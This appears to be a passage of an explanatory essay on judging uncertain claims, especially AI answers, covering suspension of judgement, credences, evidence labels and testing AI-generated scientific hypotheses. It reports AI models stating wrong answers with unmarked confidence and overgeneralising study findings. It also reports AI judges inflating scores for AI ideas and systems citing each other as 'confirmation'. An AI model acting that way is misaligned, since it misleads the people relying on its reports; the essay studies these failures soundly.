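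When a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

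Popper allowed such rescues only if the new assumption is also testable. Under this rule, the agent could not blame an undetectable influence for affecting the samples. The rule can't show in advance which permitted rescue will succeed, because the existence of Neptune and that of Vulcan were both testable, yet only Neptune was found.

Probability can help show how much to doubt each belief. Suppose the woman is 60 percent confident that the farms are the cause and, independently, 90 percent confident that the labels on the bottles are right. If both are true, nitrate must be higher below the farms. The readings show no difference, which rules out that combination. If the readings are equally likely under every other combination, her confidence in the farm hypothesis should fall to 13 percent, and her confidence in the labels only to 78 percent. Had she been just 60 percent sure of the labels,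 her confidence in the farm hypothesis would have fallen only to 38 percent. Careful labelling therefore helps make the hypothesis testable.

### Suspending judgement

Someone who neither believes nor disbelieves a claim has not necessarily suspended judgement about it. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but as Friedman remarks, they weren't agnostic about it. Considering a question isn't enough either. She describes a reader who starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial, but forgets the question when the plumber arrives. This reader has no opinion, whereas one who thinks it over and realises there is no evidence either way has suspended judgement.

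Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that people suspend judgement about questions, not statements. One person may believe *that* the farms are to blame, while another suspends judgement about *whether* they are. Someone can also suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of without having heard of sulphur, although "sulphur" is one possible answer. On her view, suspending judgement puts a question on a kind of list of things to answer, and always involves at least a mild interest in the answer.

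McGrath observes in *Being Neutral* that philosophers usually treat "agnosticism", "withholding" and "suspension of judgement" as names for the same thing. In a debate with Friedman, he imagines someone who must decide whether to dismiss an employee and expects better evidence next week. To avoid jumping to a conclusion, this person somehow stops being curious about the question. McGrath thinks the person is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that someone who has lost all interest has gone back to merely having no opinion.

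The disagreement may be partly about words, since ordinary usage doesn't settle McGrath's case. But Friedman's account suggests a useful habit for anyone who reads many AI answers. If the woman writes down "Did the farms cause the rise?" along with the sample that would help answer it, she is likely to notice when the evidence arrives. Otherwise, she may later remember the agent's explanation and forget that nobody had tested it.

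### Why suspending judgement differs from a credence of 0.5

Suspending judgement about a claim does not seem to require a credence of exactly 0.5. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) gives the example of a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing ones. If 500,001 of 1,000,001 tickets win, someone who holds a ticket should have a credence very slightly above 0.5 that it will win, but it still seems reasonable for them to suspend judgement about whether it will.

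A wider band, such as one third to two thirds, avoids this problem but meets another. Suppose a person has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a credence of 0.5. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.1 percent, and the probability that at least one is true is 99.9 percent. Friedman argues that a person with no evidence about the separate claims may suspend judgement about these combinations as well, and more claims would push the figures as close to 0 and 1 as one likes. No band short of the whole range between them would then be wide enough. (This is less convincing if the claims resemble coin tosses, because most people would happily believe that at least one of ten coins will land heads.)

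If every credence between 0 and 1 counted as suspending judgment, people would believe only what they were certain of. Del Rio objects that he can believe it is 5:26 pm without being willing to bet his life on it.

Rival explanations raise a simpler problem. Suppose exactly one of four things caused the rise in nitrate: the farms, a sewage works, a vegetable grower or a change of laboratory. The woman can suspend judgement about each, but she can't give each a credence of 0.5, because her four credences must add up to 1.

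The same credence can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A person might give a 50 percent chance of heads to a coin that landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, and to a bent coin that nobody has tossed. If each then lands heads three times in a row, the estimate for the well-tested coin hardly changes, but by Laplace's rule the estimate for the untested one rises to 80 percent. A speaker quoted in *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* calls the first credence resilient and argues that new information is generally more valuable where credences are less resilient. A credence is therefore more informative when the person reporting it also says how easily new evidence could change it.

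### A range of credences

Some philosophers would give the untested coin a range of credences instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the range to a committee in which each member holds one exact set of probabilities. When evidence arrives, each member updates in the usual way. If the members' credences in the farm hypothesis range from 20 to 60 percent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the range to 50 to 86 percent.

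Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that seems to require a range of probabilities. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red marble than a blue one, which suggests they think the probability of blue is below one third. But they would also rather bet against red than against blue, which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices, but a range from 0 to two thirds for blue does, if people prefer bets whose odds they know.

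Others explain the choices without ranges. Someone offered a bet may suspect that the person offering it knows or controls the number of blue marbles. In that case, avoiding the unknown odds is a sensible precaution against being cheated.

A range of "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent" may describe total ignorance honestly, but a person who starts there can't learn from ordinary evidence. If the committee contains every opinion short of certainty, the range never narrows, because whenever one member moves up, a more sceptical one moves up into the old position. Del Rio argues that defining suspension by ranges has serious problems too, so it seems best to record both whether the question is open and what credence or range the evidence supports so far.

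### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

People often act as though a claim were true without believing it. A defence lawyer may argue throughout a trial from the premise that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. Philosophers such as L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman call this acceptance. Unlike belief, it is voluntary, and a person can accept something for one purpose and not for another. An engineer designing a water treatment plant may accept that nitrate will exceed the limit, because building too small a plant would be a serious mistake. But the engineer shouldn't present that assumption to a journalist as a forecast.

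Pursuing a claim means working to find out whether it is true. A doctor can order a scan for a tumour that is 2 percent likely without believing that the patient has one. Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists may rationally work on a theory they have good reason not to accept, since a young theory may be promising before it is well supported. Likewise, the woman can pursue the farm hypothesis by sampling upstream while she suspends judgement about it.

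When an agent writes "let's assume the farms are responsible", it is proposing something to accept. A problem arises if the agent reports the conclusion a few paragraphs later without the assumption.

### Clifford and James on insufficient evidence

William Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, argued that believing without enough evidence is morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) retells his story of a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound. Repairs would be expensive, so he pushes his doubts aside, sincerely persuades himself that the ship is safe and sells tickets for an ocean crossing. When the ship sinks, he collects the insurance.

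Clifford thinks the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because what matters is how he got his belief. The man "would only have been not found out", Clifford says in the passage reprinted in Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe*. He concludes that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". He applies this to testimony too, as *Clifford, William Kingdon* (2021) notes in The Encyclopedia of Philosophy of Religion. He requires reasonable grounds for thinking that speakers know the subject and are saying what they believe.

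A modern shipowner could stifle his doubts by repeatedly asking an agent about his ship, describing it a little more hopefully each time, and stopping at the first reassuring answer. That answer would look like evidence, but by Clifford's standard he would be no less guilty.

William James replied in 1896 that people may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, but only when the evidence can't decide the matter and the choice is what he called a genuine option. In *The Will to Believe*, James says that a genuine option is living, forced and momentous. An option is living if both possibilities have some appeal to the person, and forced if refusing to choose has the same effect as choosing one side. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe* illustrates a momentous option with an invitation to join a year-long tour of Europe and Asia, all expenses paid, for anyone who says yes at once.

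James also denied that waiting for evidence is the neutral choice. In a passage quoted in Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011), he says that a person who waits has let the fear of error outweigh the hope of truth, and he asks what makes that fear so much wiser. For example, if a true belief gains 1 point, a false one loses 9 and suspending judgement scores zero, believing is worthwhile only above a credence of 90 percent. If a false belief loses only 1 point, the threshold is 50 percent. So even when evidence determines the credence, whether to believe still depends on how bad it is to be wrong, which evidence can't determine.

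His strongest cases are those where believing something helps to make it true. A patient who expects to recover may, on some accounts, be more likely to do so. One reply is that if confidence helps, knowing this gives the patient evidence of a better chance. But that evidence may still not support a firm belief in recovery, as when confidence raises the chance from 20 to 40 percent.

Another reply is that people can't believe things at will, so permission to believe may be of little use to them. But they can decide to accept a claim, which is enough for many choices that seem forced. If the council votes tonight on whether to pay for sampling, the woman has to either support the proposal or not. She can support it because the farms *might* be responsible, without believing that they are.

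For most of what an agent asserts, Clifford and James would give similar advice, because James also follows the evidence when there is no genuine option. The cause of the nitrate doesn't depend on anyone's faith, and she can wait for a sample. Clifford's rule still seems too strict for trivial matters, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. Moderate defenders of evidence make exceptions for these but keep high standards where a false belief could lead someone to do serious harm.

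### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Suppose the woman wonders whether the sewage works had a spill in 2023. She has no idea, so she starts from even odds. An agent searches the council's archive and finds no record of one. How strongly this counts against a spill depends on how likely the search was to find one if it had happened. Assume the search never reports a spill that didn't happen.

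If the search would find 80 percent of spills, it would miss 20 in 100 cases with a spill and find nothing in 100 cases without one. So 20 of the 120 empty searches would follow a real spill, and her credence that there was a spill should fall from 50 to 17 percent. If the search would find only 10 percent of spills, 90 of the 190 empty searches would follow a real spill, and her credence should fall only to 47 percent.

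The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule, although it is nearly right when the search was poor. Douglas Walton held that arguing from absence of evidence depends on a conditional premise, roughly that if the claim were true, people would know it. Christopher Stephens points out that no such premise holds where evidence is a matter of probability, and uses Bayes' theorem instead. The theorem implies that if finding evidence would have raised a person's credence in a claim, finding none must lower it at least slightly.

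Many poor searches can add up to a good one if they are independent. After ten empty searches, each with a separate 10 percent chance of finding a spill, her credence should fall to 26 percent. Asking the agent to search the same archive ten times doesn't have this effect, because a record that is missing from the archive will be missing every time.

She can estimate how often a search finds what it is looking for by testing it on cases she already knows. If local newspapers reported ten other spills and the agent finds eight of them in the archive, 80 percent is a reasonable guess at its chance of finding any given spill. That may be too high for spills the newspapers didn't report, since the council probably kept better records of the ones they did. She should also ask for the search terms, because an agent that searched only for "spill" would miss a report of an "unplanned discharge".

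### Labels for evidence

Intelligence services have long had to file reports they couldn't confirm. Many use the Admiralty code, which grades the source and the information separately.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
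| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade for a source and the number grade for its claim can differ widely. A good source may pass on a doubtful rumour (B4), and a notorious liar may say something that others confirm (E1). F and 6 mean that the source or claim can't be judged, so a new model without a record gets an F, whereas one that has often invented readings gets an E, the lowest grade for a source. The grades are less exact than they look. When Michael Samet asked American army officers in 1975 what probabilities the grades stood for, their answers varied considerably.

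The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two other scales. On the first, its authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. On the second, where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms: "very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 percent, and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. A finding can therefore be "about as likely as not" with high confidence, like the next toss of the well-tested coin. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took the terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

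The woman could relabel the agent's answer about the river as follows, with the agent as the source. She has opened the WHO document but hasn't yet repeated the calculation. The last claim is a prediction the agent added when she asked what would happen next.

| Claim | Admiralty grade | IPCC-style label | Her attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The WHO guideline value is 50 milligrams per litre | B1 | Stated as fact | Believe it |
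| The average reading rose by 12 percent | B2 | Medium confidence | Accept it in a draft, then recalculate |
| The dairy farms are the cause | F3 | Low confidence, limited evidence | Suspend judgement and sample upstream |
| Nitrate will pass 50 at the road bridge by the end of 2030 | F6 | Very low confidence, no probability given | Suspend judgement and note the date |

She can ask the agent to add such labels, but she should base the source grade on her own checks, because an agent that is wrong about the river may also be wrong about its own reliability.

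### Do models mark conjecture as conjecture?

Studies up to 2025 mostly found that models left out such labels. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence, an average of 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced part of the problem to the human ratings used in training, because raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty.

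Models can also remove labels that a source contains. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals. Many turned a cautious finding about the patients in one study into a general statement about a treatment. AI summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

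The models in these studies are now old, and results from GPT-5's missing-image test and from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guesses, show that developers can train models to admit ignorance. It is harder to test whether a model marks its conjectures. A factual recall test has an answer key, so a refusal to guess is easy to score. But a grader has to judge how strong the evidence was to decide whether "the farms are the cause" should have been "the farms may be the cause".

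Marking doubt helps readers. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed 404 people an AI's answers to medical questions. When the answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. Marchal and colleagues propose visual markers that would distinguish a statement based on peer-reviewed consensus from one pieced together from blogs. Readers would need to know who assigned the marker, since a model that confuses the two kinds of statement could also assign the wrong marker.

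### When a model reports its own experience

If a chatbot writes that it feels curious, nobody can check the claim in the ways described so far, because there is no outside record to compare it with. Human writing is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model trained on it would be likely to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. The likelihood ratio of the statement is therefore close to 1. The same is true of a denial, which Šekrst argues may just reflect the example dialogues that developers chose.

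Researchers can test the narrower claim that a model's report about itself depends on what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular concepts, such as text in capital letters. He added one of these patterns to a model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

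Those figures make a correct report fairly strong evidence of an injection. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the false alarm rate is probably below 3 percent, so a report is probably at least six times as likely with an injection as without. A failure to report is only weak evidence against an injection, because the model missed four out of five. If the probability of an injection was 50 percent beforehand, a failure to report lowers it only to about 44 percent.

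In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour from records of it. The first models predicted themselves better than the others could, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that was missing from the records. This worked only for simple tasks.

In a third kind of experiment, Cameron Berg and colleagues changed the activity of internal features associated with deception in a Llama model. The model claimed experience more often when they turned these features down and less often when they turned them up. But a feature that researchers label "deception" may also affect role-play or the model's willingness to repeat its trained answers, so the result does not establish that the model's usual denials are lies.

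None of these experiments can show whether the model feels anything. A thermostat's display also depends on its internal state, and hardly anyone thinks that thermostats have feelings. To infer experience from reliable self-reports, a researcher must also assume something about what makes a system conscious. Duhem's problem is severe here because philosophers and scientists disagree about that assumption far more than astronomers disagreed about their telescopes.

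In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took several scientific theories of consciousness and listed the features of a system that each theory treats as important. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their conclusions depend on a working assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body would reject the test, and no known experiment could settle that dispute.

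It is therefore reasonable to suspend judgement about whether a model has experiences, but unwise to call the question permanently untestable, as Comte wrongly did with the chemical composition of stars. People can still act on the possibility that a model has experiences. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do. Because the precaution was easy to take, the company could accept the possibility for that purpose without believing what Claude writes about its feelings.

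## Testing AI-generated hypotheses and acting before the answer is in

An agent can quickly suggest twenty causes for the rise in nitrate, but the woman can test only a few, because each test requires a trip to the river and a laboratory fee. Scientists have the same problem on a larger scale. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the search for good ideas a significant bottleneck in research, but when agents can produce ideas quickly, testing becomes the bottleneck. Alex Zhavoronkov, who heads the drug company Insilico Medicine, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that its record times for finding a drug candidate are 9 to 18 months, and that afterward "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

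### Why most positive results can be false

Suppose that agents propose 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 percent are true, and that researchers test them all. The test detects 80 percent of the true hypotheses (its statistical power) and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones. Only 80 of the 575 positive results, or 14 percent, are for true hypotheses.

| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
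| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passed one test | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Passed an independent repeat | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Passed a third test | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 (0.80/0.05), which is fairly strong evidence, but the hypotheses started at odds of 1 to 99. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again and raises the credence to about 72 percent. The second round takes less work than the first because researchers test only the 575 hypotheses that passed. However, the two rounds together reject 36 of the 100 true hypotheses.

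The repeat also has to be independent. Suppose half of the false positives came from a contaminated batch of cells, and the researchers use the same batch again. Those false positives would all pass a second time, and only about 20 percent of the hypotheses that passed both tests would be true.

Better hypotheses can help as much as better tests. If 10 percent of the proposals were true instead of 1 percent, 64 percent of the positive results from a single test would be true. Removing poor hypotheses before testing would therefore be very useful.

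### Judging ideas on paper

Another AI system could do this sorting, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses about the puzzles in scientists' own recent papers, and 5,259 of those scientists supplied usable ratings. When AI judges rated the hypotheses, their scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, against 4.36 for the scientists' own hypotheses.

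The scientists' ratings are also opinions. Scientists were more eager to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and more senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI-generated ideas, regardless of how highly they rated them.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, went further and randomly assigned each of 43 natural language processing researchers an idea to carry out. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

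| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the work | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall, before | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall, after | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The human lead at the end is less certain, because 43 projects are too few to rule out luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, and newer models may propose better ideas. Scores before the work were mostly poor predictors of scores after it, for human ideas as well, and that result is more useful to anyone choosing what to test.

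### What happened to Google's hypotheses

Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on Google's Gemini that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of its proposals. Experts chose which of its highest-ranked suggestions to test, so the results reflect their judgement as well as the system's ranking. The paper's 2025 preprint also lists results for seven drug combinations.

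| Proposal | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Slowing the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish | 3 of 5 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | The same | 1 of 3 |
| Combinations of drugs for this leukaemia | A stronger joint effect than the separate drugs would predict | 5 of 7 in one cell line, 3 of 7 in another, 2 of 7 in both |
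| Targets for treating liver scarring | Less scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, without poisoning it | 2 of 3 |

In one caption, Gottweis and colleagues write that experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses, but their own text reports these failures.

The successes are also modest. KIRA6, the only successful drug without earlier laboratory evidence, halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-leukaemia cells. But halving the growth of two other types of leukaemia cell took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less potent against them than against the non-leukaemia cells. According to Co-Scientist's own output, researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this disease. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment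 or come back. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

To judge how much credit the system deserves, a reader would need to know how often other drugs pass the same test. If 30 percent of plausible drugs slowed these cells in a dish, five chosen at random would include at least three successes about 16 percent of the time.

In a harder test, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain packages of genes spread between bacterial species. They had already worked out the answer but hadn't published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, which was that the packages use the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A guess that specific is unlikely to be right by luck. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* had described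 in 2017 how related packages cross between species by exploiting phages, so some of the background was already in print. Even so, this is better evidence for the system than the drug results, because the experiments that confirmed the answer didn't depend on the system's suggestion.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed 30 drugs. The team tested five of its top suggestions, then ten more that it proposed after the first results. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

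According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of test beads 7.5-fold. A human analysis of the same experiment put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both analyses show an effect, but its size would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial.

Parts of the idea were already in the literature. Other researchers had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease, and an earlier paper had shown that a similar drug helped these cells to clear debris. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to connect the two for dry macular degeneration. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. That objection is about how inventive Robin is and doesn't affect whether ripasudil works.

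In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) reported that they had validated their findings in cells taken directly from human eyes. A separate laboratory study, *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, found that ripasudil restored the normal shape of human retinal cells. That study investigated scarring, not the clearing of debris, so it supports further work on the drug but does not replicate Robin's result. Nature Asia (2026) notes that treatments proposed by Robin and Co-Scientist would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

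### Kosmos and its auditors

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 percent for statements about the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that interpreted the two together.

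The lowest figure matters most here because new hypotheses appear in interpretations, but it is also the least certain. Judging by the percentages, the scientists accepted 11 of 19 such statements, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, three match findings other researchers had already made but Kosmos had not read. Those three are useful tests for the same reason as the bacterial example.

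*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) is an independent audit of three hypotheses about radiation and cancer generated by Kosmos. It compares each hypothesis with what randomly chosen genes would show in the same data.

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Across four cell lines, the relationship ran weakly in the opposite direction, and 76 percent of random sets of five genes had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, though four cell lines are too few to refute much.
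- It proposed that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts part of the response in breast cancer cells. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39 percent of random genes did as well. A second gene that Kosmos named, OGT, was no better than many random ones.
- It proposed a set of 12 genes that predicts when prostate cancer will return. The set ranked patients better than 98 percent of random sets did, but 37 percent of random sets had an equally large effect on estimated risk.

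Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a clear success. But 0.39 percent of the 10,000 random genes is 39 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes in this dataset, it could easily have found one that stood out this much by chance. The audit can't rule this out because it used the same dataset, but measurements from other cell lines could.

### Rentosertib and the length of the wait

Confirmation can take a long time even when the early results are good, as with rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Insilico Medicine (2026) says that its AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reports that a Phase 2 trial, which looks for early signs of benefit and harm, began in 2023 with patients in four groups.

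AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, patients taking 60 milligrams a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from those intervals gives a range from 11 millilitres in favour of the placebo to 248 in favour of the drug. The trial also tested other doses, and picking the most promising of several groups tends to exaggerate the benefit. Liver damage was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

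These results justified a larger trial but couldn't replace one. Insilico Medicine announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. In September, the company reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first patient had taken the drug or the placebo. In that report, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Approval would then come six or seven years after the start of Phase 2, while Insilico can complete the discovery stage in 18 months or less. A successful trial would confirm that this drug works, but judging Insilico's method of finding drugs would also require knowing what happened to its other candidates.

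### Which hypotheses are worth testing

A test is worth paying for if its result could lead to a better decision, and the average improvement is called the value of information. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, and pursuing it costs 30 and returns 100 if it is true. Pursuing it without testing it yields 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10 on average, so it is better to drop it.

Now suppose that a test costing 3 would settle the question. In the 20 percent of cases where the hypothesis is true, the person goes ahead and gains 70. In the rest, they stop and lose only the price of the test. The average gain is 0.2 × 70 − 3 = 11. The test would be worth buying at any price below 14.

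| Chance that the hypothesis is true | Average gain from pursuing it blind | Average gain from testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −28 | −1.6 | Drop it |
| 20% | −10 | 11 | Test |
| 50% | 20 | 32 | Test |
| 95% | 65 | 63.5 | Pursue it at once |

At these prices, testing is the best choice when the hypothesis has between about a 4 and 90 percent chance of being true. Testing helps most at 30 percent, where pursuing the hypothesis without testing it would break even on average.

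Few tests are decisive. One that detects 80 percent of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5 percent of false ones would bring the average gain down from 11 to 7, so it is still a good buy. But suppose a test passes 60 percent of true hypotheses and 40 percent of false ones. A positive result would raise the chance only from 20 to 27 percent, which is still below the break-even point of 30. The person would drop the hypothesis whatever the result, so this test isn't worth buying at any price. (The rule for when to check an agent's claim works in the same way.)

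A hypothesis's payoff matters as much as its probability. Bao and colleagues found that scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was probable than whether it was new, which can be a mistake when tests are cheap. If a hypothesis has a 5 percent chance of being true, a payoff of 1,000 and a cost of 30 to pursue, and the alternative is to drop it, then it is worth spending up to 48.5 on a decisive test.

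The woman has four possible explanations for the rise in nitrate: the dairy farms, a sewage works, a vegetable grower and a change of laboratory. She might start with the cheap test of splitting one sample between the old laboratory and the new one. If the results differ by enough to explain the rise, she doesn't need to investigate anyone on the river. If they agree, she could test the other three explanations together by sampling the water above and below each site on the same day. An agent can help if she asks it which single observation would best separate the explanations, instead of asking for more explanations.

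### Before and after the test

She should write down beforehand which result would count against each explanation, how many samples she will take and which results she would call inconclusive. This matters more when an agent does the analysis, because it can try twenty methods in a few minutes. If each method has an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, suppose the agents ran five such analyses of each and reported only the best one. Even if every true hypothesis passed, only about 4 percent of the positive results would be true, instead of 14 percent. Running several analyses is fine if the report uses all of them. Robin, for example, can analyse the same data ten times and look for findings that most of the runs share.

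Si and colleagues were careful not to overstate their result. When they treated each of their 181 reviews as a separate data point, human ideas scored significantly better than AI ideas. When they averaged the reviews for each project, the difference could have been due to chance. Reviews of the same project aren't independent, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't confirm the difference predicted in their registered plan.

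The list of hypotheses should include the possibility that there is no effect to explain. Models rarely generate this hypothesis. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8 percent of the papers that Bao and colleagues examined, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. The woman may have to ask the agent directly how the readings could have risen if the river hadn't changed.

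It is also worth searching for earlier work before paying for a test, since the council may have sampled above the farms years ago. An agent can do this search, but Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist can miss work behind paywalls because it relies on freely available papers, and that it has little access to negative results. If an agent says that nobody has tried something, someone may have tried it without publishing the result.

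For the same reason, people should keep failed tests on record. Suppose three teams test a hypothesis that is 20 percent likely, with the same 80 percent power and 5 percent false positives as before, and one gets a positive result while two get negative ones. A reader who hears only about the positive result will be 80 percent confident in the hypothesis, but the three results together justify only 15 percent confidence. Agents that read only the published success will make the same mistake. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) also warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as a confirmation, though nobody has run a new experiment.

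### Acting while the question is open

Some decisions can't wait for the result. Suppose several families near the river drink from shallow wells. Too much nitrate is especially dangerous for bottle-fed babies. It will be a month before all the wells are tested, but the parents have to give their babies something to drink today.

Whether to act on an unsettled hypothesis depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *m* the harm of failing to act if it is true, and *h* the harm of acting if it is false. Acting does less harm on average if *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that

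*p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out thresholds of this kind for medicine in the 1970s. Suppose a patient has a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. The doctor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of bacterial meningitis, which can kill within a day, and a 90 percent chance of a viral illness that will pass by itself. If failing to treat bacterial meningitis does 100 units of harm and giving antibiotics unnecessarily does 1, the threshold for treating is a probability of 1/101, or about 1 percent. Waiting does 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, and treating does 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The doctor should give antibiotics at once, although the patient probably doesn't need them, and can stop them if tests rule out a bacterial infection.

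Following the rule can also mean not acting on the more likely hypothesis. Suppose the woman becomes 80 percent confident that the dairy farms are responsible. If a false public accusation would do ten times as much harm as delaying a true one, her threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent, so she should wait.

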